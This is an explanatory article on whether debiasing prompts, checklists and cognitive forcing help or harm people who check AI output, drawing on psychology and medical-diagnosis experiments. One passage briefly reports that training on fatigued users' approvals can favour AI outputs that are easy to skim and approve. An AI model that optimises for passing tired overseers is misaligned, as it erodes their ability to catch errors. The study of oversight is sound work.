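# When Debiasing Prompts Help Some Human Overseers of AI and Harm Others

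## What are debiasing prompts, and what would it mean for one to harm an overseer?

A debiasing prompt is an instruction or interface step given to people as they make a judgment and meant to reduce a known error in their reasoning. Psychologists wrote such prompts for human judgment in general, and researchers now propose them for people who check AI output.

Suppose a reviewer at a property firm is checking an AI system's answer that a lease has a one-month notice period. Before accepting the answer, the reviewer sees an instruction to list two reasons why it may be wrong. The reviewer finds a later clause that sets the period at three months and rejects the answer. Now suppose instead that one month was correct. A second reviewer follows the same instruction, finds a clause that covers only commercial tenants, mistakes it for the governing one, and rejects a correct answer. The instruction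 helped the first reviewer but harmed the second. Whether debiasing prompts systematically help some kinds of people and harm others, and whether those people could be identified beforehand, is an empirical question, and stating it precisely requires defining some terms.

### Overseers and their errors

An overseer is a person who decides whether to accept, correct or reject an AI output. Some overseers are raters, who score a model's answers so that developers can train the model on the scores. Others are clinicians who read a scan alongside an AI system's suggestion. Overseers also include users who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks and stop to ask for permission. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe users who approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention, a state known as approval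 fatigue. They add that if developers treat a tired user's approvals as evidence of success, training can favour outputs that are easy to skim and approve.

Automation bias is the error that most worries designers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People show this bias when they act on wrong advice or overlook problems that the system failed to flag.

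*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment on each. In the first, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Wrong suggestions were far more common than in clinical use, so the results show how susceptible radiologists can be but are weak evidence of how often they are misled in practice. In the second experiment, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the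 share of cancers found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes and to undervalue the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, explain how it can affect people who evaluate AI systems. Evaluators may assume that a model is very capable, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. That assumption may carry over to the answer in front of them, so that they have partly reached a verdict before they read the evidence.

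### Three families of prompt, and cognitive forcing

Reflection prompts ask people to examine their own reasoning without suggesting which way it should move. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* compares techniques including one such prompt, in which participants saw the words "Explain your reasoning" above a text box and had to write at least a sentence. For people who approve agent actions, Mitchell and colleagues suggest questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?", shown only when the stakes are high.

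A checklist directs attention to a fixed set of points. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave doctors a checklist called SLOW, which the doctors had to complete on screen after each case before they could go on. S stands for "Sure?" and targets overconfidence. L stands for "Look/Lacking/Link" and targets several biases. O stands for "Opposite" and targets the pull of a first impression. W stands for "Worst case scenario" and targets the habit of ending the search once they have found something.

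Consider-the-opposite prompts ask people for reasons their current answer could be wrong. The name comes from *Considering the opposite*, in which Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) traced several biases in social judgment to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler and Strack (2000) tested the idea on 60 car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter brought each expert a ten-year-old car, named a price of either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks, and asked what the car was worth. Before answering, half of the experts heard that a friend thought the price was too high (or too low) and were asked, "What would you say argues against this price?"

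Such prompts also differ in how much effort they require. Participants in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* had to write at least three arguments for the opposite view, which is much more work than answering a mechanic's question about a price.

Cognitive forcing uses a step in the interface to make people think before they can accept advice, and focuses less on what they think about. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, built three versions for a task in which people chose healthier ingredients for a meal with an AI's help. In one, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, the suggestion stayed hidden until they clicked a button.

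In practice these types overlap. SLOW contains a consider-the-opposite item, and it was also a forcing step because the doctors could not skip the list. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, combined reflection with forcing for people reviewing an AI's plan for a writing task. One version asked what assumptions lay behind a step of the plan and locked the "Next" button until the reviewer had answered for at least one step. Another had reviewers pick the most critical step and then asked, "What happens if this step fails or changes?" When a combined prompt succeeds or fails, it can be hard to tell whether the question or the enforced pause was responsible.

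### Why slower thought might help

The usual rationale for all of these comes from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic mode (System 1) and a slow, effortful one (System 2). Fast thinking relies on shortcuts that usually work but fail in predictable ways. Slow thinking can catch those failures, but people seldom engage in it unprompted because it takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues apply this theory to AI advice, arguing that people rarely analyse each suggestion on its merits and instead decide whether to follow it from a general impression of the system's competence. A debiasing prompt is supposed to interrupt this process and trigger slower thinking.

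The dual-process rationale calls for caution because fast pattern recognition is a large part of expertise, as Buçinca and colleagues themselves say. Sánchez also reports that the evidence on diagnosis does not support the common view that haste is the main cause of error and deliberation the cure. Gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and interventions aimed only at debiasing have brought inconsistent benefit. The second reviewer of the lease thought for longer but still went wrong, because they lacked the knowledge to tell which clause applied. The rationale is therefore most convincing for people who already have the knowledge to spot an error but have not used it, and much less convincing for everyone else.

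The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways consider-the-opposite might work other than by improving analysis. People may split the difference between two opposed possibilities, or the exercise may make them less certain and so push them toward a middle answer. Either process would moderate an extreme judgment that was wrong, and presumably also one that was right.

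### What counts as an effect

The effect of a prompt is the difference between how people judge with it and how the same people would have judged the same cases without it. For one person on one case,

effect = accuracy with the prompt − accuracy without the prompt,

and one of the two terms on the right is always missing. The first reviewer of the lease saw the instruction, so nobody will ever know for certain what that reviewer would have done without it. Asking the same person twice does not fill the gap, because by the second time the person has already studied the answer. Ghosh and colleagues had people rate an AI's plan and draft both before and after the extra questions, but they also ran a comparison group who merely clicked "Proceed" between the two ratings. Without that group, any change of mind that came from a second look would have counted as the work of the questions.

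Researchers can estimate a prompt's average effect, which is the mean of the individual effects in a group, by randomly assigning people to work with or without the prompt and comparing the results. In the car study, experts who gave no counterarguments valued the car at an average of 3,563 marks after hearing the high price and 2,520 after hearing the low price, a gap of 1,043 marks. Among experts who gave counterarguments, the gap was only 347 marks. Asking for counterarguments therefore reduced the influence of the suggested price on average. But no expert gave a valuation under both conditions, so we can't tell from the averages whether it made some individual valuations worse.

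They also bear on what "harm" should mean. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. After the high price, the average valuation was 3,563 without counterarguments, inside that range, and 3,130 with them, just below it. With only 15 experts in each condition and a single outside valuation, this is weak evidence that the counterarguments did damage, but it does show that a prompt can reduce a bias without bringing answers closer to the truth. Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge in a note that judges who correct for an influence that is not there may distort an accurate judgment. In what follows, "harm" means lower accuracy than without the prompt. It excludes lost time and irritation, though these matter too.

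A moderator is a characteristic, measured before an intervention, that predicts the size of the intervention's effect. This is different from predicting how well people perform. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced and very experienced readers did almost equally well when the suggestion was right (79.7% and 82.3%), but a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points in the first group and about 37 in the second. Experience was therefore a moderator, but it may not have caused the difference, since radiologists with long careers differ from beginners in other ways.

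The most common moderator in research on prompts is need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun."

A subgroup effect occurs when the same intervention affects groups of people differently. The mammography figures show one, even though every group lost accuracy. So knowing that there is a subgroup effect isn't enough to determine who gained, who lost, or whether anyone did both.

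### Three patterns of uneven effect

In this example, overseers fall into two groups of equal size, A and B. Accuracy is the share of AI outputs that an overseer judges correctly, and effects are in percentage points.

| Pattern | Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal gain | +8 | +2 | +5 |
| Gain for some, nothing for the rest | +8 | 0 | +4 |
| Sign reversal | +8 | −6 | +1 |

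"Group A benefited more than group B" is true of every row, whether the prompt helps everyone or harms half of its users. It therefore doesn't show that the prompt harmed group B. To show harm, researchers have to compare members of B who received the prompt with comparable members of B who did not, and find that those who received it did worse.

Unequal gain is easy to mistake for loss. Suppose groups A and B both start at 70% accuracy, and the prompt in the first row raises A to 78% and B to 72%. B now trails A but is more accurate than before. Buçinca and colleagues checked their designs for such "intervention-generated inequalities", in which everyone may benefit somewhat while the gaps between groups grow. They found that cognitive forcing brought larger benefits, on average, to people high in need for cognition, but this does not by itself show that anyone was harmed.

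Averages are also unreliable. An average of +1 could come from the sign reversal in the last row or from a prompt that gives every overseer one extra point. The average also depends on the share of overseers in each group. If 80% of overseers belonged to group A, the prompt in the last row would show an average effect of 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 6 = +5.2, which is higher than the average for the prompt that harms neither group when the groups are equal in size. If only 30% belonged to A, the average would be 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 6 = −1.8. An organisation could therefore test a prompt on one team, see a gain, and then make another team's judgments worse by introducing it there, even though the prompt affects each group the same way in both teams.

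That last outcome is called backfire, meaning that people who receive an intervention do worse than comparable people who do not. A backfire can affect a whole sample, but it is part of a sign reversal only if another group gains from the same prompt. Even if the average effect in group B is zero, some members may have gained while others lost by an equal amount. Because researchers cannot observe individual effects, claims about harm are nearly always about groups.

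Accuracy combines two skills, rejecting wrong outputs and accepting correct ones. An overseer's catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs they reject, and their wrongful rejection rate is the share of correct outputs they reject. Accepting a wrong output is called overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is called underreliance. Measuring either rate requires knowing which outputs are wrong, so researchers often plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the material under review. Ghosh and colleagues put one seeded error in each of three AI plans and left two other plans sound. A prompt to list reasons why an answer may be wrong pushes overseers toward rejecting it whatever its quality, so such a prompt can raise both rates.

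## When does considering the opposite backfire?

Psychologists have recommended consider-the-opposite prompts since the 1980s because experiments found that people asked for opposing reasons became less biased. In 2002, three psychologists reported that the same kind of request made people more biased when it asked for ten reasons instead of two. Knowing how these prompts are supposed to reduce bias helps in judging what that result means for overseers.

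### Experiments in which it worked

Lord and colleagues tested considering the opposite on two biases. One was biased assimilation, in which people accept new evidence on a social issue when it fits their view and find fault with it when it does not. The other was biased hypothesis testing, in which people checking an impression of someone's personality look mainly for signs that would confirm it. In both experiments, the researchers either told people explicitly to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. They told a comparison group to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

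Asking participants to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be unbiased did. If participants had merely been trying to please the experimenter, asking them to be unbiased should have worked at least as well, because it made the hoped-for result even more obvious.

The car experts studied by Mussweiler and Strack are a harder test because they knew the subject well, each with more than five years in the trade. Asking them what argued against the suggested price cut its influence by about two thirds. The researchers suggest that an expert who hears "5,000 marks" considers whether the car might be worth that much, and so recalls facts that fit the figure. Those facts then come to mind most easily when the expert makes an estimate. Asking for counterarguments makes the expert recall facts that don't fit as well.

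Politeness could explain why the request lowered the estimates of experts who had heard the high price, but not why it raised the estimates of those who had heard the low price. A mechanic may hesitate to tell a potential customer that the car is worth far less than the customer thinks, and may feel freer to be blunt when asked what is wrong with the price. There is little reason to hesitate before saying that the car is worth more. Among experts who heard the high price, those who gave more arguments also tended to give lower estimates (a correlation of −0.39), though with 15 people this could easily be chance.

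Mussweiler and Strack ran a second experiment to rule out politeness as an explanation, and its results reveal more about how a prompt can go wrong. They told 31 students that they would see randomly chosen percentages. They then asked whether the chance that Helmut Kohl would win the next German election was above or below 20% (or 80%), and asked them to estimate that chance. A second pair of questions concerned the nomination of the opposition politician Oskar Lafontaine. Before giving their estimates, some students listed three arguments that the event would happen, others listed three that it would not, and the rest listed none.

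The arguments moved students' estimates in whichever direction they pointed, but did not make students less sensitive to the random number. Without arguments, estimates after the high number were 0.76 standard deviations above those after the low number. When the arguments opposed the number, estimates after the high number were 0.38 standard deviations below those after the low number. The groups were too small for this reversal to be reliable. Still, opposing arguments improve a judgment only if their effect is roughly as large as the bias.

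Later results are mixed but mostly favourable. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, people trained to think in opposites were better at working out a hidden rule, a task in which people often test only examples that fit their first guess. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a high anchor rated a supplier's costs less favourably if they considered the opposite (5.75 against 6.21), but their ratings of its service barely changed. The difference in cost ratings was statistically significant at the usual threshold only with a one-sided test.

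Most of these successes involved asking people for only a few arguments. The students wrote three. The car experts could stop whenever they liked, and gave an average of 2.67 arguments against the high price and 1.33 against the low one. Mussweiler and Strack also describe an experiment by Chapman and Johnson in which a single reason against the anchor removed its effect.

### Two thoughts or ten

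In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied the effect of a larger request on hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think it was always likely to turn out that way. The standard remedy is to think of reasons why it might have gone differently.

In the first experiment, 56 undergraduates read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage described advantages on each side. Twenty students didn't learn who won and estimated the chance of a victory for one side. The others read that the British had won, or that the Gurkhas had, and then had to list either two or ten thoughts about how the losing side could have won. Afterwards they estimated the probability that it could have won.

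Students asked for two thoughts all wrote two, while those asked for ten managed 6.73 on average. Students asked for ten gave the alternative outcome a probability of 24.1%, compared with 44.7% among those asked for two and 55.2% among those who did not know the actual outcome. If only the content of the thoughts mattered, the longer lists should have made the alternative outcome seem more likely.

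Everyone who knew the outcome also wrote a list, so the experiment couldn't show whether listing ten thoughts had increased hindsight bias or merely failed to reduce it. Only an increase would count as a backfire in the sense used here. The question was also loosely worded. Students who knew the outcome estimated how likely it was that things "might have turned out differently", and someone could reasonably revise that estimate after learning who won.

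The second experiment, with 79 undergraduates, fixed both problems. It added a group that learned the outcome and listed nothing. Students were also now told to set aside their knowledge of the result and say what probability they would have given the actual winner without it. The table shows the average probability given to the actual outcome. For the first experiment, these figures are 100% minus the probability given to the alternative.

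| Group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 44.8% | 48.3% |
| Knew it, listed nothing | no such group | 58.2% |
| Knew it, asked for two thoughts | 55.3% | 54.3% |
| Knew it, asked for ten thoughts | 75.9% | 68.0% |

Among students who listed no thoughts, knowing the outcome raised the estimate by 9.9 percentage points, which is the ordinary hindsight bias. Among students asked to list ten thoughts, it raised the estimate by 19.7 points, about twice as much, so the request backfired. The size of the backfire is very uncertain because each group had only about 20 students. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18 points for the extra bias.

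The evidence that listing two thoughts helped is weaker than the paper's discussion suggests. Students asked to list two gave estimates 3.9 points lower than those who listed nothing, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with the task either eliminating the bias or slightly increasing it.

### Taking difficulty as a sign

The lease from earlier illustrates Sanna and colleagues' explanation. Suppose the property firm requires its reviewer to list ten reasons why the answer, a one-month notice period, may be wrong. The first two come quickly: a later clause might override it, or the AI system might have read an old draft. By the fifth, the reviewer notices that finding reasons has become difficult. Ten objections would be hard to find against almost any answer, but the reviewer takes the difficulty as a sign that little is wrong with this one. The reviewer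 therefore becomes more confident in the answer, despite having listed more doubts about it.

Good objections to a correct answer are probably harder to find than good objections to a wrong one, so a reviewer who searches freely and finds few has learned something. Requiring a large number of objections makes the search hard in both cases, so difficulty becomes a less useful sign that the answer is correct. Overseers who still rely on it would accept more AI output, right or wrong. This is the opposite of what the prompt is meant to do, and of the overcorrection that a strong counterweight can produce.

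This explanation builds on *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1991), in which people recalled either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively. People who recalled twelve had more evidence of their own assertiveness, but they rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six. Researchers call this the ease-of-retrieval effect. As Sanna and colleagues describe, the pattern reversed when people could blame the difficulty of recalling examples on distracting background music. These people no longer took the difficulty as information about themselves and went by the number of examples instead.

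Sanna and colleagues did not include a comparable test. They asked students to rate how hard the listing had been on a scale from 1 to 7, and the median was 6 for students asked for ten thoughts and 3 for those asked for two. Students who found it harder also showed more hindsight bias, with a correlation of 0.78. But that correlation pools the two groups. If everyone asked for two thoughts had rated the difficulty 3 and given a probability of 54%, and everyone asked for ten had rated it 6 and given 68%, the correlation would have been perfect even with no differences within either group. The students also rated the difficulty only at the end, when a student already convinced that the British were bound to win might have remembered the task as harder than it was.

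Among the car experts, the relationship was the opposite. Those who gave more arguments against the high price tended to be influenced less by it. The two results are compatible because the experts chose when to stop. An expert who gave four arguments probably thought of them easily, while a student who gave seven had been asked for ten and fell short.

### How well does the ease-of-retrieval effect hold up?

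In *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) combined 582 effect sizes from 263 studies. They found that asking for many examples instead of few had a medium-sized effect on average. They estimated that publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often, might account for up to a third of that effect.

Their results only partly support the proposed mechanism. In studies that followed the standard design, the feeling of ease accounted for between a third and a half of the effect, so something else must produce the rest. People asked for many examples may also start to think of counterexamples, or ease may make people more confident in whatever they have come up with. But giving people a different explanation for their difficulty changed the effect as the theory predicts, and so did choosing people with strong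 existing attitudes.

Weingarten and Hutchinson also discuss personal characteristics that might affect how much people rely on the ease with which thoughts come to mind. Some earlier papers suggest that experts rely on it less and that people who trust their intuition rely on it more. Researchers disagree about the effect of having a personal stake in the topic. Two early papers reported that people with a stake relied on the number of examples rather than on how easily they came to mind, which would mean that conscientious overseers are at less risk. Others argue that people who think harder pay more attention to their own thoughts, including how easily those thoughts arrive, and so should show a larger effect.

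All of this assumes that the effect exists. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reanalysed the same data in *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), on the blog Replication Index, and concluded that it may not exist. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if journals prefer significant results, small published studies will show larger effects than big ones. Researchers can get a corrected estimate by fitting a line to the relationship between effect size and sampling error, then extending it to an imaginary study with no sampling error.

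Weingarten and Hutchinson's two versions of this correction gave correlations of 0.10 and 0.19. Schimmack noticed that seven tiny samples strongly influenced the line. Six came from a single dissertation that divided 198 children into groups of seven to nine. When Schimmack gave larger studies more weight, the first version's estimate fell to 0.006, with a confidence interval from −0.040 to 0.052. A new collection limited to published tests also gave an average near zero. In that collection, 83% of the tests were significant, but Schimmack's model implied that only about 8% would have been if every test had been published.

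Schimmack's reanalysis isn't decisive on its own because a few large samples strongly influence the weighted line, as Schimmack acknowledges. But Yeager and colleagues found no effect when they repeated the original assertiveness experiment in a nationally representative sample of 1,323 people. A preregistered replication by Groncki and colleagues, who committed to their analysis before seeing the data, also failed. The ease-of-retrieval effect is therefore much less secure than it looked when Sanna and colleagues used it to explain their results.

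An effect could still exist in particular settings. Schimmack points to stronger results where people had little settled knowledge, such as when they judged how expensive a store is after recalling some of its low prices. Few American undergraduates have firm opinions about a war in Nepal, whereas people usually do about their own assertiveness. An overseer checking an answer in an unfamiliar field may be more like the undergraduates, so the hindsight experiment is worth repeating, though it may not succeed.

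No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the 2002 experiments. The meta-analysis can't take the place of one because it includes both experiments, as Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021) records. Several of the other studies it lists on hindsight and ease are also by Sanna and colleagues.

Problems with Sanna's later work are another reason to want independent evidence. Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012. Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012) reported that the psychology researcher Uri Simonsohn had earlier presented Sanna, Sanna's co-authors and a former employer with evidence of "odd statistical patterns" in Sanna's work. National Geographic's *Another psychologist resigns after a data detective's investigation* reported that neither university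 would reveal the outcome of the investigation or the reasons for the resignation. By January 2013, eight of Sanna's papers had been retracted. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (2013) covered the eighth, which was about feelings of ease in judgments of the past and whose retraction notice described the data as invalid. The 2002 paper does not appear to have been retracted, and problems in later papers do not prove that its data are wrong. But two small experiments are weak support for a general warning, and the retractions make it more important than usual to repeat these two.

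In a more recent paper on hindsight, *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) asked 112 online workers and 166 psychology students to read about four studies and explain how each could have turned out differently. People who knew the real results showed little hindsight bias. The researchers speculate that explaining an alternative had removed the bias, but everyone had to give an explanation, so there was no comparison group. They also asked for only one explanation per study, so they did not test the effect of asking for ten.

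### Dose and person

Even if the 2002 result is real, it is a finding about dose. Sanna and colleagues randomly assigned students to list no thoughts, two or ten, so the groups differed in how many thoughts they were asked for, and only by chance in the kind of people they contained. The experiment shows that asking for ten was worse, on average, than asking for none. It can't show that the prompt harmed one kind of student and helped another, because a quota of ten may have increased everyone's bias by the same amount.

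The effect of the number of objections requested might also explain why the same prompt affects people differently. Suppose one overseer can think of eight objections before the search begins to feel hard, and another can think of only two. If both are asked for five, the first would finish comfortably and become more doubtful of the AI's answer, while the second would struggle and become more confident in it. The effect would then reverse sign between people, harming those with less knowledge or less practice at arguing against themselves.

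But this reasoning has a gap. In the 2002 experiments the difficulty came from the quota, whereas a person who struggles with a small request may know why. A reviewer with no training in property law might think "I can't judge this" instead of "there must be nothing wrong with it". Like the background music, the lack of training would explain the difficulty in a way that has nothing to do with the answer. If so, some novices would be protected by knowing that they are novices, and people who overestimate how much they know would be at greatest risk.

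The nearest evidence on people comes from a 2004 experiment by Hirt and colleagues, as summarised by Munnich and colleagues. Participants considered alternative winners of a basketball division. Those high in need for cognition became less biased towards the outcome they had been focusing on when the alternative was easy to imagine, such as a different strong team winning. The benefit carried over to their judgments about American football and television comedies. A personal trait and the difficulty of the task together predicted who benefited, but the summary does not cover whether anyone became more biased.

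To show that a prompt harms a particular group, researchers would have to measure the relevant trait before anyone sees the prompt. They could give overseers practice answers and count how many sound objections each person finds in two minutes. Then they would randomly assign people at every level of that ability to list no reasons, two reasons or ten while checking AI outputs, some with planted errors. People who list nothing should spend as much time on the outputs as the others, so that extra study isn't mistaken for an effect of the list. At each level of ability, the researchers would compare the accuracy of people asked for two reasons with that of people asked for none.

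The 2002 experiments cannot show a sign reversal, meaning a negative effect among people who find few objections and a positive one among people who find many. Comparing people who said afterwards that the task was hard with people who said it was easy would not reliably show one either, because the prompt itself may have changed how they answered.

The same experiment could test the explanation. Some of the people asked for ten reasons would first read that almost everyone finds it hard to think of ten, whether or not the answer is correct. If overseers go wrong because they take their difficulty as a sign that the AI is right, that warning should reduce the harm. Another group could read ready-made objections instead of thinking of their own, much as judges do in experiments that show them arguments for and against an AI's answer. If accuracy fell as much in both groups as it did among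 people asked for ten reasons without the warning, difficulty would not be the cause, and the objections themselves would be a more likely one.

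## Do reflection and checklists help professionals?

The undergraduates in the hindsight experiments knew little about the war they were judging. Medicine is a good field for testing how prompts affect trained people, because doctors know a great deal about diagnosis and researchers can give them cases with established answers. None of the trials below involved AI. The doctors were mostly checking their own first diagnoses, whereas an overseer checks an answer someone or something else produced, so the results may apply only partly to oversight.

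### A checklist that doctors liked

O'Sullivan and Schofield tested SLOW, their four-item on-screen checklist, in a randomised trial. They wrote ten short cases, each meant to trigger a particular bias, and recruited medical students and doctors of every grade, partly through social media. Half of the participants used the checklist.

Users of the SLOW checklist solved 2.8 of the ten cases on average, against 3.1 in the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 fewer solved cases to 0.45 more, so the trial doesn't show that the checklist did harm. It is evidence against the benefit the researchers had planned for, which was one extra solved case in ten.

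That conclusion holds only if participants used the checklist properly, and many may not have. About 300 people signed up, but most quit early or rushed through with one-word or nonsense answers, leaving 76 usable participants instead of the planned 168. Those in the checklist group took only about 11 seconds longer per case than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people just clicked through the checklist. Some cases also left little room for any prompt to help. For example, only one person in either group solved the case about base rates.

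The good opinion of SLOW came from separate interviews, in which 20 students and doctors at an Edinburgh hospital thought aloud as they worked. The first quarter of them had no checklist and the rest used SLOW. Those who used it liked it and felt it made them more thoughtful and accurate. They had not taken part in the trial, so nobody knows whether the doctors whose scores showed no improvement would have felt one. The interviewer also knew some of the participants, and thinking aloud may slow people down with or without a checklist. Still, an organisation that asks its overseers whether a prompt helps could get enthusiastic answers about one that does not improve accuracy.

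The interviews showed one benefit that the trial could not have detected. Some doctors who got the diagnosis wrong made a safer plan for the patient after considering the opposite, because they allowed that they might be wrong.

### Going back to the case

Silvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and their colleagues have had more success with a longer exercise, structured reflection. As Mamede and Schmidt (2017) describe it in *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, a doctor reads the case and quickly writes down the most likely diagnosis. The doctor then lists the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the findings that would be expected if it were right but are missing. The doctor makes the same three lists for each alternative diagnosis before reaching a decision. This includes considering the opposite, but every objection has to come from the evidence, so someone checking a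 lease this way would have to reread it.

Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte (2008), in *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses*, gave 16 cases to 42 residents (doctors in specialist training) in Brazil. Each resident diagnosed some cases by reflection and others by quick pattern recognition. Reflection made no significant difference overall, but it improved accuracy on complex cases and had no effect on simple ones. A direct test of that contrast was significant, though not by much (a p-value of about 0.04). The effect of reflection therefore depended on the complexity of the case, and differences between doctors cannot explain this because every resident diagnosed both kinds of case in both ways.

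Mamede and Schmidt think reflection has little effect at both extremes of difficulty. Simple arithmetic shows why:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × share of those corrected) − (share right at first × share of those spoiled).

Reflection should most improve the accuracy of people who often go wrong but know enough to see why. If a doctor's first impression were right in 95% of easy cases, correcting half of the errors would raise accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. If a student were right in 20% of very hard cases and knew enough to correct at most one in twenty errors, reflection would add no more than 4 points. That gain would disappear if reflection also led the student to change one in five correct answers to wrong ones.

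In two of the studies that Mamede and Schmidt review, reflection improved residents' accuracy on complex cases by close to 40% or more. These figures overstate the gain to expect in ordinary work, where easy cases are more common. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) combined 26 studies of reasoning tools and estimated a small average improvement.

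Vaguer requests to reconsider help less. In one experiment that Mamede and Schmidt describe, doctors could choose which diagnoses to revisit. They revisited only 8%, although about 40% were wrong. Their average score on the revisited diagnoses rose from 0.64 to 0.90, but their score over all cases barely moved, from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2, because they left most of their mistakes alone. The habit of reflecting also doesn't seem to persist without a prompt. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, residents who had studied and explained the procedure were no more accurate on new cases one to three weeks later than residents who had not.

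Results for beginners conflict. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, found that neither a short nor a long version of guided reflection was more accurate than first impressions. They suggest that students may reason analytically even when asked for a first impression, in which case the prompt would add little. But in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, students who reflected on skin conditions were substantially more accurate than those who did not. So students may still benefit from reflection, and whether they know enough about the particular cases may matter more than their level of training.

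### Naming what to look for

In a 2020 brief, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) divided diagnostic checklists into two kinds. General checklists, which the brief calls process-focused, prompt doctors to examine their own thinking, with items such as "what else can it be?" Content checklists list things to examine or diagnoses to consider. General checklists still circulate despite poor results. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review from January 2026, describes one, TWED, that prompts doctors to consider threats, what else could be wrong, the evidence, and dispositional factors that may be influencing them.

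The lease example shows why the difference could matter for people who lack knowledge. The reviewer who wrongly rejected the one-month notice period had considered an alternative and found a clause that seemed to support it, so they would have confidently answered yes to "Have I considered alternatives?" Being asked which type of tenancy each clause covers might have exposed the mistake. A general question can only remind people to use what they already know, while a specific one can also show them where to look. It won't help someone who finds the right clause but can't understand it.

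Early trials of content-specific checklists were encouraging. According to AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists*, cardiology trainees in a 2013 study by Sibbald and colleagues averaged 0.39 errors with a checklist for reading electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and 1.04 without it. In another of their studies, a checklist for examining the heart raised residents' accuracy from 46% to 51%, but only if they could examine the simulated patient again. Structured reflection also helped only when people could go back to the evidence.

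Both kinds of checklist had disappointing results in a later comparison. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, randomly assigned 61 trainee doctors to a general list, a content list or a plain request to check carefully. The general list had items such as "Did I consider the inherent flaws of heuristic thinking?" The content list named six features of the recording: rate, rhythm, axis, hypertrophy, ischemia and intervals. Ten of the 20 ECGs contained a trap. In five, the patient's history suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The other five had a second problem that a reader might miss after finding the first.

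Neither list reduced errors significantly, and the general list did not help even with the traps it was meant for. The comparison may understate the lists' benefit, because even the people without a list had just watched a presentation on diagnostic error and the value of checking. But other general interventions have failed too. In a trial by Sherbino, included in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, training in cognitive forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors.

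Content lists may leave out the right answer. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) asked 90 medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients with shortness of breath. One group gave only a final diagnosis. A second had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. A third did the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which contained the right one for half of the patients. The researchers warned students that the list could be incomplete.

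| Condition | Correct diagnoses | Adjusted difference from no prompt, in percentage points (95% interval) | Average confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 49% | – | 59.1 |
| Prompt to write down alternatives | 53% | +4 (−5 to +14) | 65.5 |
| Prompt and list with the right diagnosis | 75% | +23 (+11 to +34) | 72.8 |
| Prompt and list without it | 43% | −3 (−15 to +9) | 68.3 |

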